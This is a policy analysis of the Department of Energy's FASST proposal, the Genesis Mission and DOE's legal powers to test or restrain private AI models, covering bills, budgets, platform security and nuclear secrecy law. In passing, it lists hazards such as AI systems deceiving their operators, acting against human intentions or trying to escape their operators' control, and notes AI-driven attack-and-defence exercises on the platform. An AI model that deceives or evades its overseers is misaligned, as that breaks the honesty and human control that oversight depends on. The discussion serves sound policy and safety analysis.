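David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, announced FASST in May 2024 and asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for emerging technologies, told Axios that the programme would concentrate on problems that private companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in (*DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*). In July the department published a roadmap and promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" (Department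 of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The first part was data. The laboratories' instruments and simulations produce enormous amounts of open and classified data, but much of it is in formats unsuitable for training models. The second was a new generation of more energy-efficient supercomputers. The third was "safe, secure, and trustworthy" models, and the fourth was applying them to problems such as battery materials, fusion and the electricity grid.

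AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) describes a talk in which Stevens roughly estimated the scale. He listed 11 possible models, each needing about 100 people to develop and evaluate, or 1,100 people for all 11. He put the total at around 2,000 new staff. Building the models could "completely consume" Frontier and Aurora, and some 200,000 researchers might use the finished models each day.

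Only the third part dealt directly with frontier risk, and much of that part was also about building AI. The U.S. Senate bill to authorise FASST describes it most fully. The bill would have required DOE, within three years, to develop the mathematics and computer science needed for frontier AI and to produce leading models for open science and national security. DOE would also have developed AI tools to predict and counter nuclear proliferation, chemical and biological attacks, and threats to infrastructure. It would have studied reliability and alignment, which the bill defines as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

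This research could have been useful because scientists who train their own large model can examine its weights and every stage of its training, which outside testers of a commercial model often can't do. DOE expected FASST to provide insight into how AI systems behave at scale. But a model trained on plasma physics may not fail in the same ways as a commercial agent that browses the internet and writes code, so some of the findings might not have applied to the models that worry the government most.

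Under the bill, DOE would also have developed safety methods that other agencies and private companies could readily apply, but no company would have had to adopt them.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

As introduced in July 2024, Manchin and Murkowski's bill, S. 4664, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. An authorisation permits spending up to a set amount, but Congress normally has to pass a separate appropriation before an agency receives any money. Even if the bill had become law unchanged, FASST could have received much less than the full $12 billion.

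The FASST proposal's main provision on frontier AI security was a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The energy secretary would have run it in consultation with the secretaries of defence, homeland security and commerce, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA. The programme's first task would have been to categorise the risks relevant to DOE's work, including at least seven hazards. An AI system might produce information that should be classified, or help someone generate nuclear weapons information, create other threats such as chemical or biological ones, or write malware. It might also undermine public trust, deceive its operators, or act on its own against human intentions.

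It is a good list for 2024, and the last two hazards go well beyond the laboratories' traditional expertise. But Manchin oversold the bill when he told a hearing that September that it would "verify the safety of new large language models". The bill did not require developers to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. It directed DOE to seek partnerships with companies, which could decline. The only regulations it required concerned the electricity grid, where the federal energy regulator would have had to consider how utilities use computing to process requests from new power plants.

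The definitions were also a little careless. One of the five conditions for a "foundation model" was that it performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Another clause required DOE to build the best possible foundation models for open science. Taken literally, the two clauses would have required DOE to build models for open research that were dangerous or could easily be made so, which was presumably unintended.

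The Senate energy committee rewrote the bill in November 2024. It kept FASST's four parts and the risk programme but removed the $2.4 billion a year, leaving the amount entirely to the appropriations committees. It added two hazards to the list: hackers compromising an AI system's data, and any other emerging risk the secretary identified. It also gave more weight to cybersecurity and energy technology, and devoted at least one of the eight planned research centres to energy technology.

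The longest addition was a section on spying. The committee noted that about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The section would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to set a policy for assessing visitors from certain countries and to advise the laboratories about visitors who posed a risk. The laboratories could have ignored the advice, but DOE would have had to tell Congress every three months how often they did.

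In September, Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici introduced H.R. 9671, a House bill with almost the same name as the separate Department of Energy AI Act (U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024)). The House bill would authorise $300 million for each of the six fiscal years from 2025 to 2030, or $1.8 billion in all. Some summaries mistakenly give the $300 million a year as the cost of the Department of Energy AI Act.

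| | Senate bill, July 2024 | House bill, September 2024 | Senate committee's version, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | No sum for FASST |
| Research centres | At least eight, with at least $30 million a year each | At least two | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
| Work on AI risks | Evaluation programme and seven listed hazards | Research, and a list of risks for officials to draw up | Evaluation programme and nine listed hazards |
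| New researchers | At least 500 | No number | At least 500 |

The House version would hardly have expanded DOE's AI work. AIP reports that the department asked for $455 million for AI in fiscal year 2025, 53% more than it spent in 2023, which puts 2023 spending at about $297 million. The House bill would have provided almost exactly that amount, although the two figures may not cover the same projects. The House also wanted DOE to manage the risks of its own AI projects according to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute.

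### The arguments at the time

Supporters said the government was falling behind. Stevens argued that American companies led the world in commercial AI while the federal government underinvested in AI that was neither commercial nor military. He said the companies were interested in models for science but couldn't afford to train them on DOE's huge datasets.

Stevens was probably right about the government but too pessimistic about the companies. Commercial systems such as o3 at Los Alamos and AlphaEvolve at Oak Ridge proved useful for much of the work he expected only the government to pay for.

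Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money and time, in a statement quoted by Utility Dive. This is reasonable for buildings and expertise, but Stevens's own estimates implied that DOE would need thousands of new staff, and more supercomputers if other scientists were to keep using its existing ones.

At the September hearing Manchin also displayed a chart in which China had 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States 13%, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). He told the other senators that the chart showed how far behind the country was. Paper counts are a poor measure of this, because AI companies publish little about their best models. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge offered better evidence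 of what the laboratories could do when he said that his laboratory had worked with AMD and Microsoft to develop software that could train a model with a trillion weights on Frontier. However, fully training such a model takes far more computing time than showing that the software works.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, AMD, Intel, Arm and Micron wrote a joint letter supporting FASST. All five sell or design components for large computers, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD built Frontier, so their support is weak evidence that FASST was good for security.

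The most serious objections were about theft. John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, cited a 2022 study by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, which found that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Congress had also required a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories. Barrasso said the contractor delivered an unclassified report in 2023, which the energy secretary then classified. He suspected the department wanted to hide its failures. His account is one-sided, and he also objected that outsiders couldn't check it.

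Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist who otherwise praised FASST, told Axios he worried that if DOE alone held the models trained on classified data, an adversary who broke into one would have "a single point of attack". At the hearing he added that federal research security rules didn't adequately cover projects that laboratories share with companies. FASST would have depended heavily on such projects.

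Manchin himself asked whether Congress was paying the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to recreate what DOE already had. Fu and Gleason replied that the NSF trains people and gives many researchers access to computers, while the laboratories take on problems that need large teams. Fu also said DOE was negotiating an agreement to bring its expertise to the AI Safety Institute, but she did not propose that DOE take over the institute's work.

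### How the proposal ended

Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that the House science committee approved its bill on 25 September, and AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. The Senate bill cleared committee on 19 November, two weeks after the presidential election, and also went no further. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. Manchin, who hadn't run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

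Neither bill reached a final vote, so Congress never had to give a reason for refusing the money. The most likely reason is the budget. Reed had predicted the problem in 2023, and the emergency funding he thought necessary never came. Kaushik estimated that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years, while the House was offering less than two billion over six. The bills also came late. Dabbs (2024) noted in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* in July that the initiative depended on money from Congress, and by then the election was less than four months away.

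DOE was still asking the public how to design FASST that autumn, with a deadline of 11 November. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replied with *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (Lockwood, 2024), which advised the department to keep its existing process for awarding computer time. He thought this process already resembled the way AI start-ups find computing suppliers. In separate notes, he called AI governance the programme's most compelling aim and wrote that he didn't know the schedule because nobody had funded the programme. FASST ended when the Biden administration left office.

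FASST's failure probably hurt AI for science more than it hurt security. NNSA had begun testing Claude a month before Turk announced FASST, and it continued after the bills failed. But DOE lost the chance to study alignment and deception on its own large models. The bills would also have legally required it to keep evaluating AI risks, whoever was president.

President Trump's Genesis Mission took up FASST's plans for scientific data, new computers and applications. The 2025 budget law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for NNSA, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The total is about a ninth of what Manchin and Murkowski had wanted for a single year. In December 2025 DOE announced more than $320 million in awards to start building a shared research platform, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in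 AI for Science* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal separately revived the idea of a DOE risk-evaluation programme in a September 2025 bill, this time with a legal requirement for developers to take part.

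## What the Genesis Mission does and does not cover

President Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. Unlike the Senate's FASST bill, the order includes no programme for evaluating AI risks. The mission's first year is good evidence of how DOE runs a large AI effort with companies, universities and other agencies, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI security, because the order gives DOE no part in overseeing the companies that build frontier models.

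### The executive order

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The aim is to train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them to speed up research. DOE must build and run the American Science and Security Platform, which will combine supercomputers, cloud computing, datasets, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. For instance, a scientist who wants a better battery material might ask an AI agent to search old experiments, simulate promising candidates, and have a robot make the best one.

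Parts of this were already working in December 2025, according to Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* quotes him telling a House committee about software that books time on a supercomputer, analyses the results and starts an experiment.

DOE shares leadership of the mission with the White House. The energy secretary is responsible for it inside the department, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Poneman recommended a similar arrangement for AI policy, with the White House in charge and DOE as a partner to other departments.

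The order sets its deadlines in days from the signing. In calendar dates, they were:

| Deadline | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks it could use |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments directed by AI |
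| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Report to the president |

Several clauses deal with security. The platform must meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classified information and supply chains. Partners outside the government must follow uniform and "stringent" rules on access to data, models and computers, and must comply with export controls. DOE must vet everyone who wants to use the platform, write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and decide who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

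These rules protect the platform and what is on it. When a university chemist asks to use one of DOE's models, DOE can check her background, limit the data she sees and close her account if she misuses it. But if an AI company discovers that its own new model can help amateurs make nerve gas, the order doesn't entitle DOE to examine that model or delay its release, even if the company is a Genesis partner.

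The order therefore assigns DOE one of the five functions, building, and part of another, protecting, which is limited to the platform. It contains nothing about testing private models, regulating their developers or verifying agreements with other countries. DOE's annual report must cover the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships, and DOE can use it to ask for new legal powers. The report does not have to cover security breaches or dangerous capabilities.

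The order doesn't require DOE to test its own models for dangerous capabilities before sharing them. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, saw the mission as a chance to modernise oversight of research that people could use for good or harm, especially in biotechnology. One Genesis grant went to Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who develops AI for designing genomes, according to Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. Such work could lead to new medicines and better crops, but people could also misuse some of the tools.

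Vetting users is enough only while a model stays on the platform. Gil told the House committee that some Genesis models would be classified and others open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Once DOE has published a model, it can't take back the copies. Other rules may already require the laboratories to check a model before publishing it, but the order leaves the matter to DOE.

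### Partners and projects

DOE signed its first Genesis agreements with companies in December 2025. IFP counts at least 24 organisations with memorandums of understanding, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. These memorandums record what the two sides intend to do and are usually not binding.

By March 2026 Anthropic was missing from the list of collaborators on the Genesis website, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Trump had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, so the mission's access to a leading developer depended on a conflict that didn't involve DOE. DOE didn't directly answer questions about the company's role.

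DOE opened a consortium for companies, universities and philanthropies in February. It had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November, when FedScoop put industry's total contribution at $2.5 billion. The companies are contributing mostly computing time, model access and tokens. Google, for example, promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP. These contributions are useful to scientists but hard to value, since a company can count its own products at list price. DOE also can't use them to pay its staff.

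*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DOE published its list of 26 challenges on 12 February. They include fusion energy, water supply forecasts, cheaper nuclear cleanup and digitising old nuclear records. Some concern national security, such as detecting nuclear threats and keeping nuclear material from spreading, but none of the goals in IFP's summary involves testing or controlling commercial AI. The list grew to 33 in July, when other agencies joined. One addition has the Pentagon and NNSA using AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

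IFP thinks DOE has taken on too much, and notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal. DOE is trying both to solve particular problems and to build a platform for all scientists, which are different tasks. IFP would choose a few challenges whose results outsiders can measure, and praises the nuclear energy challenge for aiming to halve schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. The advice is sensible, though IFP concedes that members of Congress might resist a shorter list that left out laboratories in their own states.

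DOE's March call for Genesis Mission proposals offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Gil told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that this was about two and a half times the response to DOE's next-largest call. On 22 July, less than 12 weeks after the 1 May deadline for the smaller grants, DOE announced 278 winners, fewer than 6% of the applicants.

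Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Most last nine months and receive between $500,000 and $750,000. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply.

In October DOE added six small projects and 12 large ones. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) puts the cost of the large ones at $159 million, an average of just over $13 million each. In one of them, Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, hopes to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes. The first-year total came to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*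 (2026).

Genesis shows that DOE can bring together many institutions and review their proposals quickly. But researchers join to compete for grants, and companies join to get access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities in return for what they contribute. A company that joined a testing programme would have to hand over an unreleased model, wait for the results and perhaps fix a fault, so the same companies might be less eager to join. NNSA's work with Anthropic and CAISI's agreements with developers are better evidence that companies will accept testing, and neither depended on Genesis.

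### The budget and the dispute over research funds

Genesis started without a large budget of its own. IFP reports that most of the money came from DOE's regular annual funding, including the Office of Science's budget and funds the laboratories can spend on research of their choice. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) notes that the first $320 million, in December 2025, went largely to the national laboratories. Awards for research teams have since exceeded the $293 million offered in March, with about $250 million in July and $159 million in October. DOE is presumably counting on future budgets to pay for the later years of the longer projects.

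For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would coordinate DOE's part in Genesis. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the money would pay for several AI supercomputers. The White House also proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview*.

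Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. According to AIP, the House committee's bill would increase Office of Science funding by 1% instead of cutting it, and includes a request for a DOE briefing on future support for Genesis. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. That is about a fifth of what Manchin and Murkowski wanted for FASST each year, and less than 1% of the $54.2 billion for the whole department reported in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

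In late November 2026, DOE was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire at midnight on 11 December. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee on DOE's budget, had said in October that he expected a full-year bill to pass before then.

DOE has made it harder to argue for more money by not naming a total. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April that it needed "a lot more" but that the exact amount was difficult to define. Gil also wants a bipartisan law to establish the mission permanently. Without one, a later president could end Genesis as easily as FASST ended.

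Other agencies have promised more than $5 billion, but they have their own missions, and DOE probably can't direct most of this money. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from 2027's. The NSF promised more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. Yet Liu's *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026) reports that the White House had proposed cutting the NSF's total budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. If Congress agreed to the cut, the government could spend more on AI for science even as its total science spending fell sharply.

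Scientists were already worried about the Office of Science in late 2025, because DOE was setting up new offices and could form them from parts of it. An anonymous observer of DOE told Cho, a science journalist, "We can't abandon the rest of science". By November 2026, there were also reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

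Gil and his critics could both be partly right. He had told FedScoop earlier in the year that DOE was launching much of the mission with money Congress had already approved for 2026. Any of it spent on new AI projects was unavailable for other research, so critics have reason to complain. But managers often have discretion over which projects to fund, and changing priorities is different from spending money that Congress reserved for something else. Researchers can also recover some of the money by working on AI. Isaacs applied to Genesis after the government ended another programme that supported his laboratory.

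An AI security programme would need its own appropriation to avoid the same dispute. Otherwise DOE would have to fund testers and secure computers with money from research that the laboratories and their supporters in Congress want to keep.

### The platform and its security

DOE first showed the platform to a large audience on 22 July 2026, at a summit in Washington. After several delays, it played a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed a Model Access Gateway that lets users choose a commercial AI model and start work without waiting for their institution to buy access. Users will also be able to access the laboratories' datasets and simulation tools, and connect their own tools.

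The demonstration came about a month before the deadline. The order asked DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability, so DOE met the requirement on a lenient reading. A stricter reading would require a platform that scientists outside the development team can use on a real problem, and a video is poor evidence of that. DOE published the list of challenges 20 days after it was due at the White House, but the order gave the White House 30 days to review the list, so DOE may have sent it on time.

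The remaining deadlines are harder to check because the order doesn't require DOE to publish the documents. The most important of these for security is the plan for adding outside data securely. FedScoop noted in April that the plan's March deadline had passed but didn't report whether DOE had met it.

DOE had hoped that research teams would start work by 1 July, but it announced the winners three weeks after that date, and the larger awards came in October instead of September. These are small delays for a programme of this size. It is too early to judge the science, since the first nine-month projects will finish around spring 2027. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. Even with an agreed measure of productivity, a year or two of growth at that rate would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

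Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said the developers had spent months working to let people from any partner institution sign on with a single account. In such a system, a user logs in at her own university or company, and the platform accepts that institution's confirmation of her identity. This is convenient, but it makes DOE depend on the security of every partner, as Wentz feared.

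The July winners represent 342 institutions. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance per year of an intruder taking over one of its platform accounts. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99³⁴², or about 97%. DOE should therefore expect intruders and limit what each account can access. Vetting users doesn't solve this problem, because an intruder may steal the account of someone who passed every check.

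DOE has started to prepare for such attacks. Gil said in February that the teams building the platform were already using AI to attack and defend it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. This gives the laboratories practice against AI-driven hacking, which would help them protect other computers. They learn much less from it about whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon or would try to escape its operators' control.

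At the December 2025 hearing, members of Congress asked about AI agents acting without limits and about foreign adversaries copying Genesis models. Gil promised strong protection but said the one failure he could see was "that we don't move fast enough". Speed is a reasonable priority for someone building a research platform, but a safety tester may have to delay a model that its developer and many scientists want to use. The Genesis order does not require DOE to do that.

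The gateway could give DOE some influence over private developers. DOE could refuse to offer a new model through it until the developer had let NNSA test the model for nuclear risk, and could write this condition into the model-sharing agreements that the order already calls for. The condition would have limited force because a company that refused would lose only its place on the platform, and DOE relies on these companies for much of the mission's computing. Anthropic's disappearance from the list of collaborators suggests that Genesis can continue without a leading developer, but the disappearance followed a presidential order and had nothing to do with the results of a safety test.

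## What legal power the department has over private AI developers

DOE can keep a company that refuses to cooperate off the Genesis platform, but it would need legal power over private firms to make the company delay a release or submit to a test. The legal power it has mostly covers nuclear technology, energy and its own contractors. The strongest law is the Atomic Energy Act, which the government used in 1979 to block publication of a magazine article for about six months.

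### Restricted Data in private hands

The act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. This applies to everyone, including people who have never held a clearance. If someone is about to commit the crime, the attorney general can ask a federal court for an injunction forbidding it. DOE can't stop a publication by itself. It identifies the secret, but the Justice Department has to seek the injunction, and a judge decides whether to grant it.

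A lesser offence covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person expected harm, but the U.S. Code limits the fine to $12,500. A cleared employee of an AI company who told colleagues too much about an NNSA test might commit this offence.

In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent DOE a draft article on how hydrogen bombs work and asked it to check the technical details. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. DOE concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part, but the magazine refused. Ten days after the draft arrived, the government obtained a temporary court order blocking publication.

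A federal judge imposed a longer ban later in March and explained why in Warren (1979), his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He accepted that some of the information was public but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He doubted that it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He also reasoned that people could later repair the damage to press freedom if he was wrong to ban the article, but that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

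On its own, this comparison would justify banning almost anything with a small chance of leading to catastrophe. Warren also required evidence of "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm, a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He relied on sworn statements from the physicist Hans Bethe and others about one article. The government would have much more trouble producing such evidence about a model that nobody outside the company had examined.

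No higher court decided whether Warren was right. That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story. The precedent is therefore a preliminary order from one district judge, issued without a trial, and no other court has to follow it. The injunction against the magazine also didn't stop the newspaper from printing the information, and this problem would be just as serious if several AI companies had models that could work out the same secret.

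Morland worked out something the government already knew and had classified. DOE has occasionally gone further and classified new private inventions. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a laser process for enriching uranium since 1992, and the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. DOE later announced that the energy secretary had classified some details of the process as Restricted Data. The owners did not contest the decision, according to the newsletter Secrecy News (2001), so this case didn't test the power in court either.

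According to Secrecy News, the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice in 1972 telling "any person" working on isotope separation, the basis of uranium enrichment, to report any process that worked. The commission would then advise on what to keep secret. DOE could issue a similar notice asking AI developers to report any model that produces a plausible weapon design. This would cost little, and companies might welcome clear instructions. But they would have to look for such designs themselves, and without cleared experts they would be poor judges of what to report.

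### A model that generates weapons information

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how to design a weapon component and gets a correct answer that the Department of Energy considers classified. The user now has Restricted Data, and so does the company if it stores conversations. Under the department's rules, an unauthorised release doesn't automatically declassify information, so the answer could remain classified even if the user posted it online.

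Prosecutors can't charge a chatbot, so they would have to charge the user, the company or its staff. The user is the easiest to prosecute if he knowingly sends the chatbot's answer to a foreign weapons programme. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to show that it "communicated" the secret and had reason to believe someone would use it against the country.

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson read the act broadly. They see a high chance that a developer would be liable even if its model had combined only public sources, as Morland did. They argue that Warren more or less inferred the editors' "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon help with nuclear weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence against them.

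This argument is stronger against a company that knows about a particular dangerous answer and does nothing than against one that has only issued general warnings. DOE officials had told the magazine's editors directly that publication would harm the country, whereas a developer surprised by its own model has had no such warning. The broad reading could also discourage testing, because a company that looked for nuclear risks and published what it found would give prosecutors more evidence than one that never looked.

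DOE's argument that a model's weights are classified would be stronger if the company published them. When a company runs the model itself, it can filter the answers, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the answers would be classified. Filters offer little protection once anyone can download the weights. The government could seek an injunction before publication, but it would need convincing evidence that people could extract classified information from the weights.

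DOE might get that evidence with a subpoena, a legal demand for testimony or documents. Zhang and Henderson say the energy secretary could subpoena a developer whose model DOE suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets. It is less certain that a court would treat a terabyte of weights as a document or make a company run new tests for the government. DOE would also need some reason to suspect the particular model, because the subpoena has to serve a purpose under the Atomic Energy Act.

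An injunction would be hard to word. Warren could forbid specific passages of an article, but a model can express the same idea in many ways, and most of the people who would have to block that idea lack clearances. In 1979 he offered the two sides a cleared panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer to settle the disputed cuts. A similar panel could help because its members could see both the secret and the model's answers.

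The First Amendment might protect a developer less than it protects a magazine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the amendment probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model, but not its weights. The paper acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, and one let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software.

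DOE's authority over nuclear secrets might also interfere with state laws. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths with nuclear or other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could override the nuclear part of such a law. If so, a state's testing rule could fail in court even though DOE had no equivalent rule.

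### The department's other powers

DOE controls exports of nuclear technology under 10 CFR Part 810. An American company needs the energy secretary's authorisation before it helps a foreign programme produce special nuclear material, and the rule covers technical advice as well as equipment. Many civil projects in friendly countries have a general authorisation, but others need specific approval. The rule doesn't cover public information.

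If a foreign enrichment company used an American chatbot to solve an unpublished engineering problem, DOE could argue that the developer had exported nuclear technology without permission. This would be a new use of the rule. The developer could respond by refusing questions about enrichment or blocking certain customers, and still release the model everywhere else without a government test.

Research agreements and contracts let DOE set almost any condition that a company will accept. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks conditions on federal funding among the most promising tools the government already has. DOE could require a supplier to give NNSA each new model 30 days before release, and could cancel the contract or sue for damages if the supplier didn't comply. But a company that earns most of its money from the public might accept either consequence.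 Having a copy of o3 at Los Alamos also doesn't entitle the laboratory to OpenAI's next model.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can allocate scarce supplies, collect information from industry, and make companies fill defence orders before others. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that the act's definition of national defence includes energy production. An executive order divides the power over orders and supplies among six agencies, and DOE holds it for energy. DOE could, for example, make a manufacturer deliver a transformer to a power plant ahead of other customers.

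In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to require AI companies to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department rather than DOE. President Trump revoked the order in 2025 before any court had ruled on it. DOE could at most claim a similar power to collect information for its energy duties, which don't include finding out what weapons information an AI model can provide.

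Legal analysts disagree about how broadly the act applies. The Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* lists it among the laws the White House could use to address AI, and CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes some of the act's powers as potentially broad. LawAI found several of the public arguments against Biden's order unconvincing. It suggests that the government could, in theory, allocate chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements, but calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive. DOE might try the same with electricity, though no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

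In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read the act much more narrowly. They see its information-gathering power mainly as a way to find weak points in supply chains, and conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model doesn't fit any part of the act. Mark and Scher add that the law is meant to increase supplies, while a safety regulator would restrict a product. The narrow reading is more convincing for DOE in particular, because cutting off a data centre's electricity would be a very indirect way to test a model for nuclear risk.

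DOE can fine its contractors, including those that run its laboratories, for breaking its rules on nuclear safety, workplace safety and classified information. Some of these rules extend to subcontractors, so an AI company could be fined if its staff mishandled classified information while working for a laboratory. The rules don't apply to a model that the company trains for the public in its own data centre.

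The department's main experience regulating private firms outside its own sites is with household appliances and industrial equipment. Under a 1975 energy law, DOE sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators, furnaces and electric motors. Before selling a model, manufacturers must test it by DOE's method and certify the result. DOE can also test products itself, fine companies and stop the sale of products that fail. It doesn't license nuclear power plants, a job Congress gave to a separate agency in 1974.

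Energy efficiency standards for appliances are the closest DOE's legal powers come to a compulsory test before release. They give the department practice at writing test methods and checking companies' claims. However, a refrigerator's electricity use is easy to measure and stays much the same after the sale, while a user may find a new way to get dangerous answers from an AI model months after its release. Manufacturers also usually have several years to meet a new standard. DOE might be able to set an efficiency standard for AI servers, but it couldn't use one to ask what the software running on them can do.

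### When a developer refuses a test

Suppose a company finishes training a general-purpose model and plans to release it in three weeks. NNSA asks to test it first, and the company declines. Nobody has seen the model reveal classified information, and there is no sign that the company trained it on any.

| Power | Compels a test? | Delays release? | Obtains the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data controls | No, without grounds to suspect a nuclear secret | Only if a court agrees, on evidence DOE doesn't have | Possibly by subpoena, with grounds for suspicion |
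| Part 810 export rules | No | No, though they might restrict some foreign customers | No |
| Agreements and contracts | Only if the company has promised one | Only if the company has promised to wait | Only copies the company has agreed to supply |
| Defense Production Act powers for energy | No | No, except perhaps indirectly through electricity or equipment | No |
| Contractor safety rules | No | No | No |
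| Appliance standards | No | No | No |

The Atomic Energy Act is the only one of these laws that might help, but DOE would need evidence of a nuclear secret to get access to the model, and it would need access to the model to find that evidence. The government did not face this problem in 1979 because the editors had sent it the article.

DOE's position would improve if a company employee reported that the model produced a detailed warhead design. The department could then issue a subpoena and have its experts examine the answer. If they found a secret, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop the release. It needed ten days in 1979, about half of the three weeks before this release, so it would have to act quickly. If the company published the weights on the first day, people could copy them long before a judge read the evidence.

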